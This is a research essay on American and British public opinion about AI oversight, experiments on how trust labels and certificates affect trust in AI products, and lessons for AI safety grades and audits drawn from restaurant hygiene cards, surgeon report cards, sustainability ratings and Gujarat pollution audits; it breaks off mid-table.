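In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and AI risk became a much bigger political issue. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. Inflation and the cost of living still ranked first, at 61%.

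Distrust of AI companies' leaders was high. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 45% of adults had no trust in them at all, 29% had "not so much" and only 3% had a lot. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

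The evidence that the alarming news made people distrust the industry is weak. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that general opinion of AI improved from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable in early October.

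People seem to have made AI a higher political priority without becoming much more hostile to it. Properly testing the effect on trust would require answers to the same question about AI companies from just before and just after September, which these polls don't provide.

### Which checks people want

Independent experts usually come first when pollsters ask who should oversee AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, respondents preferred independent experts to both the government and the companies for testing AI systems before release (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Anthropic and Navigator Research asked different questions and got similar rankings.

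| Survey | Question | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should run safety tests before release? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | 43% | 20% (federal) | 15% |
| Navigator Research | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | 48% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% |

The ranking is more informative than the percentages, which depend on the question and on how many answers people could choose. None of the questions named a specific expert, and someone who favors independent experts in general may have doubts about METR after learning that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies.

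Many Americans seem to object more to an AI company setting its own safety rules alone than to companies having any part in the rules. In the Gallup survey, only 16% would let each company write its own rules, but 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set, and 54% wanted the government to write rules for the companies.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. It found that 89% supported requiring companies to disclose the safety test results of their most powerful systems, and 89% supported requiring independent review of those systems before deployment. A smaller share, 81%, supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system. Democrats and Republicans were no more than four points apart on any of the three proposals, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

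Those figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the published answers to these questions don't include a "not sure" option. On other questions in the same survey, between a third and just over half of respondents said they were unsure or didn't know enough. Still, uncertainty alone can't explain the large majority Quinnipiac found, with 86% in favour of requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 9% opposed and the rest giving no opinion.

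Anthropic asked people to choose the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity. Legal liability for harm was the most common choice, at 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth, at 44%. Only 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Many people may approve of audits but consider them a poor substitute for being able to sue.

Although the public supports oversight, many people distrust the regulations that AI companies propose. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought these proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% thought they served both purposes equally, and 33% were unsure. A company that calls for audits may therefore get little credit for it, even from people who want audits.

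Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe. Of all 1,690 adults, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) describes the first two figures as coming from "the rest", which makes them sound like shares of the people who had an opinion, but the three figures add up to 100%. Among people who chose a side, about 68% picked the government and 32% picked Anthropic.

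The question was about a dispute then under way between Anthropic and the government over a new model, so the answers are weak evidence of whether Americans would generally prefer a government inspector to a company's safety team. When asked about such disputes in general, 49% said the government should have the final say, 15% said the companies should, and 35% were unsure.

This preference is consistent with two-thirds of the country doubting the government's ability to regulate AI, because someone can expect a regulator to do a mediocre job and still prefer it to a company judging itself. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey that asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between the two approaches. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led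 ones by 62% to 24%. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

The British results suggest that people want a regulator to be independent of politicians as well as companies. TechRound reports that in a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 84% feared that the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

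### What people say would raise their trust

In *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, Just Capital comes closest to asking people directly what would make them trust AI more. The organization, which studies how companies can win public trust, surveyed 1,000 adults online on 18 August 2026. It found that 72% would support pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said doing so would increase their trust in AI models.

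At least 17% of adults therefore supported a slowdown without saying it would increase their trust. They may want safer models and care little about being reassured. A company that treats evaluation mainly as a way to win trust could misunderstand these people, who might be satisfied only if the evaluation led to changes.

Daily AI users were the most enthusiastic about a slowdown, with 78% supporting it and 72% saying it would increase their trust. They were also more likely to think it would be a major problem if a slowdown led to more competition from Chinese models (46%, compared with 33% of all adults).

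Just Capital's page gives inconsistent figures for whom these daily users want to monitor AI safety. It first reports that 23% of them prefer a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, and 18% prefer a coalition of AI industry leaders. It then reports that 29% of daily users prefer an industry coalition, compared with 18% overall. The first set of figures almost certainly describes all adults, because a federal agency with 23% could not have been daily users' favourite if 29% of them chose an industry coalition.

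Daily users are therefore considerably more open to industry-led oversight than other people, but most of them still did not choose an industry coalition. No single option was popular with the public as a whole, and one in five people said they were not sure who should do the monitoring.

The survey appeared alongside a review of what 1,002 of the largest US-based companies disclose about AI. Just Capital looked for nine kinds of disclosure, including board oversight, data protection, human oversight and the effect of AI on jobs. It found that 498 companies, including 48 technology companies, disclosed none of them. Salesforce was the only company to cover all nine.

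Board oversight was the most common disclosure, made by 26% of companies, and 119 companies disclosed nothing else. From that alone, readers can learn who is responsible for AI but not what those people do about it. Only 10% of companies had published a policy or principles on preventing harm, deception or manipulation, and 14% had a policy or principles that mentioned human oversight.

This count covers a much wider group of companies than the safety grades do. It includes Anthropic and OpenAI, but most large American companies use AI without developing frontier models. Just Capital has a financial interest in companies worrying about the results, because it sells them a tool for comparing their disclosures with public expectations.

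In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 76% of Americans said companies weren't transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. But disclosing more won't necessarily make these people trust companies more, because many will never read the disclosures and those who do might find bad news in them.

Trust can easily appear to rise when people are asked different questions before and after an event. TechRound describes British workshops about Magic Notes, an AI tool that transcribes and summarises conversations for social workers. Beforehand, 13% of participants were satisfied with the existing social care process. Afterwards, 74% thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks. The workshops may well have reassured people, but comparing these two figures can't prove it.

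### How wording and sponsors affect the answers

Small changes to a survey question can change the results considerably. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways within one poll, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The effect was even clearer when it asked about banning local data centres. The ban had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

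Survey results also depend on whether people have an easy way to express doubt. In a 2025 survey that Stanford HAI cites, 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were not sure. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found much more agreement when it asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. In June and July 2026, 68% said too little, 8% too much, and 1% were unsure.

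The two questions also differ in substance, because someone can think the government has done too little so far and still worry that it will overreact. A politician could cite Annenberg to claim overwhelming public support for regulation, and an opponent could reply that most people in the other survey did not say regulation would fall short. Annenberg's figure was up from 65% in the spring, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

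The name attached to a proposal can also affect support for it. Verasight asked respondents about a plan to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund. Half were told that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half were told only that a senator had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. Among Republicans, it was 48% and 59%. Support for an audit might also depend on who proposed it or who carried it out.

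Several of the organisations that ran these polls want particular policies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which also publishes the AI Safety Index, AI companies came fourth among the bodies people thought should determine how advanced AI is developed, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations. The AI Policy Institute has published polls favouring regulation since 2023, when 82% of voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

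A sponsor can choose questions that suit its argument, so any single percentage calls for caution. But sponsorship doesn't explain the basic result, because Anthropic had good reason to prefer a figure higher than 15%, and Pew and Quinnipiac don't sell AI models.

None of these pollsters reported asking whether people had heard of the AI Safety Index or any other safety grade. Awareness is probably very low. Only 51% of adults in Verasight's June survey had heard of Anthropic's Claude, so few of them probably knew about Anthropic's C+ safety grade.

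Similarly, people can support independent audits without following the results, and saying yes to a pollster takes no effort. The 89% who want outsiders to check powerful models may include many who would never hear about a METR review, or who would dismiss a favourable one because the company had invited METR in. If a review found serious problems, some of the strongest supporters of audits might reasonably trust the company less.

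## Experiments on how labels, certificates and disclosure change trust

Experiments can show whether a certificate changes how much people trust an AI product, which polls mostly can't. Researchers show people a product with and without a certificate and compare how much they trust it. In most of these experiments the certificate raised trust, but the products were mostly fictional, so people were responding to certificates that weren't based on real audits.

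### Labels for AI that has passed an audit

A certification label is a mark showing that a product met a set standard. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a sample of 302 Swiss adults that matched the population in age and gender. The survey used a real label, the Digital Trust Label from the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative. To earn it, a company has outside auditors check its service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. A committee of auditing experts then checks the auditors' report. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. Three years would be far too long for a frontier AI model.

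Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again as systems that had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes cases and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points, respectively.

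Scharowski and colleagues concluded that the label had more effect when the stakes were high, but the evidence for this is thin in the case of trust. Trust ratings rose by more points when the stakes were high, although the changes also varied more from person to person. The average change divided by its standard deviation was 0.51 for high stakes and 0.50 for low stakes. The gap was clearer for willingness to use the AI, at 0.48 for high stakes and 0.27 for low stakes.

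The lack of a control group is a bigger weakness. Just before the second rating, participants had to say whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. By then they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for, and some may have raised their ratings to stay consistent with that answer.

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the label. Eleven understood "security" roughly as the label's designers meant it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" as intended. Some interviewees pointed out that the label didn't show how often the AI was right, and worried that it could encourage "blind trust". In the survey, trust rose even though only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

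In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the control-group problem by randomly assigning who saw a label. Participants in the first two experiments imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. The third experiment added fictional systems for university admissions, music and television series. A simple label certified the AI as trustworthy, and a detailed one also listed seven European Union guidelines for trustworthy AI. The table shows how much higher people who saw a label scored on seven-point scales than people who didn't.

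| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the AI's competence | Trust in its goodwill and integrity | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128, mostly in Germany | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| Second | 232, mostly in Germany | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| Second | The same 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| Third | 846, mostly in the UK | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

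The detailed label raised trust in the AI's competence more than three times as much in the second experiment as in the third. One likely reason is that De Almeida and colleagues recruited their first two groups through social media and direct messages, and the third through a paid panel that resembled the UK population. The third result is the best guide, and it still shows that a logo and a short explanation raised trust in the AI's competence by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The stakes made no difference, which fits the trust ratings in the Swiss survey once they are adjusted for spread.

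*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, although trust increased when participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may explain part of the disagreement with *Beyond Black Boxes*, whose third experiment gave people reasons to trust the issuer by describing a specialist foundation and a panel of experts. Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study most wanted seals that verified the AI system itself, but understood these seals least.

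A label on one product can also make people think less of an unlabelled one. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues asked participants to rate two AI systems in turn. People who had first seen a labelled system rated the second, unlabelled one 3.92 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who had seen no label, and their intention to use it was 0.29 points lower. If this happens outside the laboratory, a company that can't afford an audit will lose some trust when its rivals get one, even if its product is just as good.

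### The wording and level of a label

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people a description of either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked about three driving scenarios and general attitudes to AI in cars. Every participant got a description, so the experiment can't show whether either one increases trust compared with none.

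The choice of word had no detectable effect on how much people blamed the AI, held it accountable or felt confident using it. The average answers to each question differed by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The wording did affect answers to two of eight questions about accepting the technology. People who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that they would find it easy to learn to use and that it cares about people's well-being, but they were no more willing to use it.

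The result on ease of use could well be luck. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and with eight independent questions there is about a one in three chance that at least one will reach significance by accident. The well-being result is stronger (p = 0.003), with the odds of a more favourable answer roughly 1.6 times as high. But this group had read that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so they may have been repeating the description. The result is still slightly worrying, because a car's software doesn't care about anyone.

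Labels with several levels are closer to safety grades. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants with a low, intermediate or high rating for data security and privacy. As the rating went up, trust and willingness to pay rose and anxiety fell. Text labels produced more trust than traffic-light symbols, but people would pay a larger premium for a higher rating when it appeared as a symbol.

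A follow-up study, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), tested a traffic-light label for overall trustworthiness. Pfeuffer showed 100 people in Germany and Austria AI-generated pictures of products, each with an invented brand. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green, and the statistical evidence for this is very strong. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random, without testing any products, and told participants only that the colours showed how well a product met seven European criteria overall.

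People who were generally more trusting of AI, or who rated their own knowledge of it highly, reacted more strongly, trusting green products more and red products less. If the same is true of safety grades, they will most influence people who already feel they know something about AI.

People trusted products with a yellow light, the closest thing in these experiments to a mediocre safety grade, about as much as products with no label. The labels also had no apparent effect on trust in the brands. When participants later rated the brand logos, their answers were about 25 times more likely if the labels had no effect on brands than if they had one. Grades might still affect a company's reputation, since each participant had seen 16 unfamiliar logos, each with a single product, and few people would remember which one had come with a red light.

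### Whose certificate people accept

Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked 404 people in the UK about eight uses of AI, including predictive policing, medical imaging and mortgage pricing. Each participant considered one kind of certifier and rated their approval of it from 1 to 7. The study described all the certifiers as applying the same international standards, so only the certifier's identity differed.

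| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government did significantly better than commercial certifiers and companies that certified themselves, but its lead over non-governmental organisations could be due to chance. The preference for government was clear only for health and safety uses; there was no clear favourite for social services or finance. Blösser and Weihrauch chose the UK partly because trust in government was low there, so the government's first place is more impressive than it would be in a country where people trust government more.

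Commercial auditors and companies checking themselves tied for the lowest approval, which is the most awkward result for AI companies. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, or may have assumed that anyone working for profit would put money first. Hiring a commercial auditor may therefore do little to reassure the public, even if the auditor does excellent work. A non-profit such as METR might start with a small advantage, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

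Approving of a certifier is also different from trusting the product it certifies, though Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal had a larger effect among people who trusted its issuer more. But people who trust institutions may also be readier to trust AI. If so, a more popular certifier would not necessarily make a seal more persuasive.

### When a certified system fails

Most of these experiments end before anyone has used the product. In one online study, however, 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Each used either a certified or an uncertified system, and the systems varied in reliability. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study for business customers, reports that participants initially rated their trust at 3.53 for the certified system and 3.19 for the uncertified one. They were also slightly less vigilant about the certified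 system (3.67 compared with 3.87).

Once people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust. But when the system performed badly, the certificate lowered trust indirectly. It had raised people's expectations, so poor performance disappointed them more, and more disappointed people trusted the system less.

The study supports one way a certificate can backfire, by making a failure more damaging. It does not show that people trusted an unreliable certified system less overall than an unreliable uncertified one, because the certificate may have helped in other ways. People with an unreliable system were better at following its correct advice if it was certified.

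The participants could also discover the system's faults, whereas ordinary users of a frontier model rarely learn whether it would help a criminal. An undeserved certificate for that kind of safety could therefore mislead people for years, and they might learn that it was wrong only after a disaster.

### Why silence should look like bad news

A company can also avoid the risk of a bad label by publishing nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why this shouldn't work. If customers know a company could easily prove its quality, they should take its silence as a sign of poor quality.

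Suppose five AI companies have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each knows its own score and can either prove it for free or say nothing, but can't lie. The public knows the five scores but not which company has which, and trusts a silent company according to the average score of the companies that would stay silent.

| Scores of the silent companies | Trust in a silent company | Companies that gain by publishing |
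|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

Every company except the one with the worst score publishes, and that company gains nothing by staying silent because everyone has worked out its score. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it happens without a law requiring disclosure.

The argument depends on the public being suspicious enough of silent companies. If people keep giving every silent company a 50, the companies that scored 30 and 10 will stay silent and get 20 and 40 more points of trust than they've earned.

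*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) tested the theory in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The first players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones. The second players should have guessed very low when the number was hidden, but many were not suspicious enough and guessed too high unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

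The public gets very little feedback of that kind about AI companies. Nobody regularly reveals how safe a secretive company turned out to be, so people have few chances to learn what a company's silence usually means. A company with poor safety practices may therefore be right to expect that publishing little will hurt it less than publishing the truth.

In Pfeuffer's two experiments, people trusted unlabelled products about as much as products with an intermediate rating. Pfeuffer calls this trust unjustified, but it was a fairly sensible guess, because the experimenter, not a company, had removed the labels. A missing label is a bad sign only when a company could have chosen to hide a poor rating, so these experiments don't test how people react to a company's silence. *Beyond Black Boxes* doesn't test this either, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants outright that the unlabelled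 systems had not received a certificate. It does suggest that a silent company would lose more trust if somebody pointed out its silence, especially next to a rival's label.

Safety graders can treat silence as a bad sign, which many of the laboratory players failed to do. The Future of Life Institute does this when it gives a whistleblower policy zero because it found no information. This is fair because a company can publish a whistleblower policy with very little effort. It is less fair for the details of how a company protects its model weights, because publishing those could help a thief. Grossman and Milgrom's argument assumes that disclosure takes no effort and carries no risk, so it gives much less reason to assume the worst when a company withholds security details.

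It also assumes that companies can prove what they disclose, which AI companies mostly can't do alone. A careful company may then find it hard to stand out from a careless one that makes the same claims. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studies hidden AI quality as a possible "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones and sellers of good products struggle to get a fair price. An independent audit could make the careful company's claims believable, if people believe the auditor.

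### How to test a mediocre grade or a redacted audit

Most of these experiments tested a label on a fictional product, which online participants saw in a single sitting. None showed people a C+ for a real AI company, an auditor's criticism or a redacted report, so a company grade may not affect trust in the same way. A C+ might lower trust among people who had assumed the company was excellent and raise it among the many Americans who already expect the worst. The effect might also depend heavily on whether people knew that C+ was the highest grade any company received.

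A useful experiment would randomly assign people to read about the same company with no grade, with a C+, or with a C+ and its rivals' grades. Other groups would read an auditor's conclusion that the risk is low, either alone or with a warning that the company's argument for it was inadequate. To test redaction, researchers could show people the same audit in full, with the company's redactions, or with those redactions and the auditor's statement on whether they were justified. METR won the right to make that kind of statement at Anthropic, but readers may not know how to use it.

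Researchers should also measure what people do, because people can say they trust a company without risking anything. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on AI lie detection, told some participants that the AI had been right in only one of five cases, and recorded whether people switched their guesses. Researchers could test company grades in a similar way by having participants spend real money on one of two AI services, then contacting them a month later to see whether they remember the grade.

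Such a study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. About 100 people were enough for each of Pfeuffer's experiments because every participant saw every colour of light. A study of company grades couldn't do the same, because people would remember the first grade they saw when judging the next.

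The study should also vary the quality of the evidence. Some participants would read an audit in which outsiders tested the model themselves and could publish whatever they found. Others would read an equally favourable audit in which the auditors saw only what the company gave them and the company could veto the report. Trust ought to rise more after the first audit. If it rises as much after the second, companies can gain the same trust with a weaker audit that is cheaper and much less likely to find anything wrong.

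## What grades, disclosure and audits did in other industries

Outsiders have graded and audited frontier AI companies for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether the checks work. Restaurants, hospitals, factories and power stations have been graded or audited for much longer. These checks changed how firms behaved in some of those industries but mostly affected paperwork in others.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

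In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, but few customers knew the results. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card for its window. The card showed an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and only the numerical score for anything lower.

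*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) covers 13,544 of the county's restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average score rose from about 75 to 90, but the county had also changed its scoring rules twice. Jin and Leslie attributed about eight points of the rise to the first change and two to the second. The cards added 4.4 points where restaurants had to display them and 3.3 where display was optional, so the raw increase was more than three times the cards' effect. The AI Safety Index also changes its indicators, so readers who compare only its raw scores could make the same mistake.

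Before 1998, changes in a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display their grade cards, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant), rose by 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. Owners now had good reason to clean their kitchens, but also to plead with the inspector, and inspectors may have become more lenient once a low score could drive customers away.

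To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-related illness, which inspectors couldn't influence. Admissions fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found citations of Jin and Leslie's result in 61% of the adoption debates they could identify.

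Ho and colleagues showed in the same paper that the finding was probably wrong. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. Southern California had experienced one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, linked to contaminated eggs, and cases had been falling since about 1994. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like a benefit of the cards.

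Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading policy, and found the same apparent effect. In Orange County, which had no grades, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen compared with central and Northern California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, but suggested the cards might have helped neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this implausible for a region of 55,000 square miles. The supposed benefit also appeared across the whole region in the first three months of 1998, when inspectors could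 have reached only some of Los Angeles's 20,000 restaurants, so the eggs are a much better explanation.

The cards may still have prevented some illness. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so the numbers vary widely, and in an earlier version of the paper Ho and colleagues warned that better-designed tests could miss even a substantial effect. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the cards still seem to have changed where people ate and the scores inspectors gave. It is less clear that they made kitchens cleaner, because the hospital admissions were the main evidence that inspectors had not simply become more lenient.

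Customers also have to see a grade when they are choosing. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced those intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got a warning became less likely to get another. People choosing a chatbot will probably never see its maker's safety grade.

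A business that doesn't disclose its grade may still have a good one. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants decide whether to reveal their grades. Economic theory predicts that the best restaurants would be the most eager to do so, but the American Economic Association reports that many with top scores chose not to. Inspectors still visited every restaurant, so researchers could tell which of those that hid their grades were clean.

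### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Leslie warned against applying the restaurant results everywhere. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that if someone graded health insurers, they "might start modifying their behavior to get the best grade", even if the criteria were poor. This had already happened in heart surgery.

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon examining a patient can notice dangers that are not recorded in the data.

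Suppose a surgeon operates on 50 fairly healthy patients, of whom one dies, and 50 very sick patients, of whom five die. The death rate is 6%. If the surgeon had turned away all the very sick patients, the published rate would have been 2%, but ten of those patients would have died instead of five. Adjusting the rate for how sick the patients were reduces the temptation to turn people away, but only a perfect adjustment would remove it.

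*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this behaviour in national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994, comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states. After the report cards appeared, hospitals in those two states performed more bypass operations but shifted them from sicker patients towards healthier ones. Costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments instead. In a separate survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

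Earlier studies of New York had concluded the opposite, that report cards greatly improved care. The findings differ mostly because the researchers counted different patients. The earlier studies looked at patients whom surgeons had chosen to operate on. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, a group that surgeons could not select.

The report cards did some good by helping match sick patients with suitable hospitals. The study covers only the first few years, and some hospitals may have improved later. Its conclusion depends on assuming that nothing else changed the treatment of heart patients in those two states at the same time. A similar assumption failed in Los Angeles, but the surgeons' answers make it more believable here.

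AI companies can choose what gets graded, much as surgeons chose their patients. A company can run only the tests its model will pass if graders look at published tests, or keep a more dangerous model for its own staff if they look only at the model it sells. Graders would get a more accurate picture by asking about every model a company uses and every test it ran, including tests it abandoned, as Dranove and colleagues counted the patients surgeons had turned away.

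### Why sustainability raters disagree

Investors can buy ratings of how well companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. These ratings resemble AI safety grades more closely than restaurant cards do, because a rater combines many different things into one score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014.

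The average correlation between two sustainability raters was 0.54, where 1 means their scores rise and fall exactly together. For credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, the correlation is 0.99. The sustainability raters agreed least about corporate governance, with a correlation of 0.30. The six raters scored 0.55 on a standard measure of reliability, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for even tentative conclusions.

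Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, which let them calculate where the disagreement came from:

- *Measurement* accounted for 56%. Two raters might both assess how a company treats its workers, but one counts how many leave and the other counts lawsuits.
- *Scope* accounted for 38%. One rater might include political lobbying while another ignores it.
- *Weight* accounted for only 6%. This is disagreement about how much each category should matter.

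These raters would still have disagreed almost as much if they had all used the same weights, even though people who dislike a grade often criticize its weights. If AI safety raters are similar, they would gain more from agreeing on how to measure, say, the quality of a company's security than from arguing about how much security should count.

The raters also showed a halo effect. A rater that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others, even after Berg and colleagues allowed for the company's general quality. Similarly, a reviewer who admires an AI company's research may grade its governance more generously.

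When raters disagree, a company has less reason to improve, because if it falls in one rating it can point to another. Agreement can also be dangerous because raters can all be wrong, as the major credit rating agencies were about many mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

### How Gujarat fixed its pollution audits

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year. The High Court set up the system in 1996 with several safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports, but the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

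In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
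| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the auditor's work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers had the same colleges back-check a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The regulator limits soot and dust in boiler smoke to 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported only 7% of these plants above the limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants in the top quarter of the permitted range, but the back-checks put only 19% there. The auditors seem to have made up readings that were low enough to pass without being so low that they attracted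 attention.

The new rules cut auditors' false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Better auditors replacing worse ones doesn't fully explain the drop, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the second year, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that the plants' average pollution had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They had the most to fear, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the water or power of roughly one plant in ten.

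Some auditors continued to cheat under the new rules. Audits placed 39% of plants just below the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

### What an honest auditor earned

The researchers' figures allow a rough estimate of what an auditor stood to gain by lying about a dirty plant. They estimated that proper measurement cost about 26,000 rupees per audit. The table assumes that a false report costs nothing to write. It also assumes that, under the new rules, a false report puts the auditor in the lowest pay band and an honest report puts the auditor in the highest.

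| | Profit from a false report | Profit from an honest report | Effect on future work |
|---|---|---|---|
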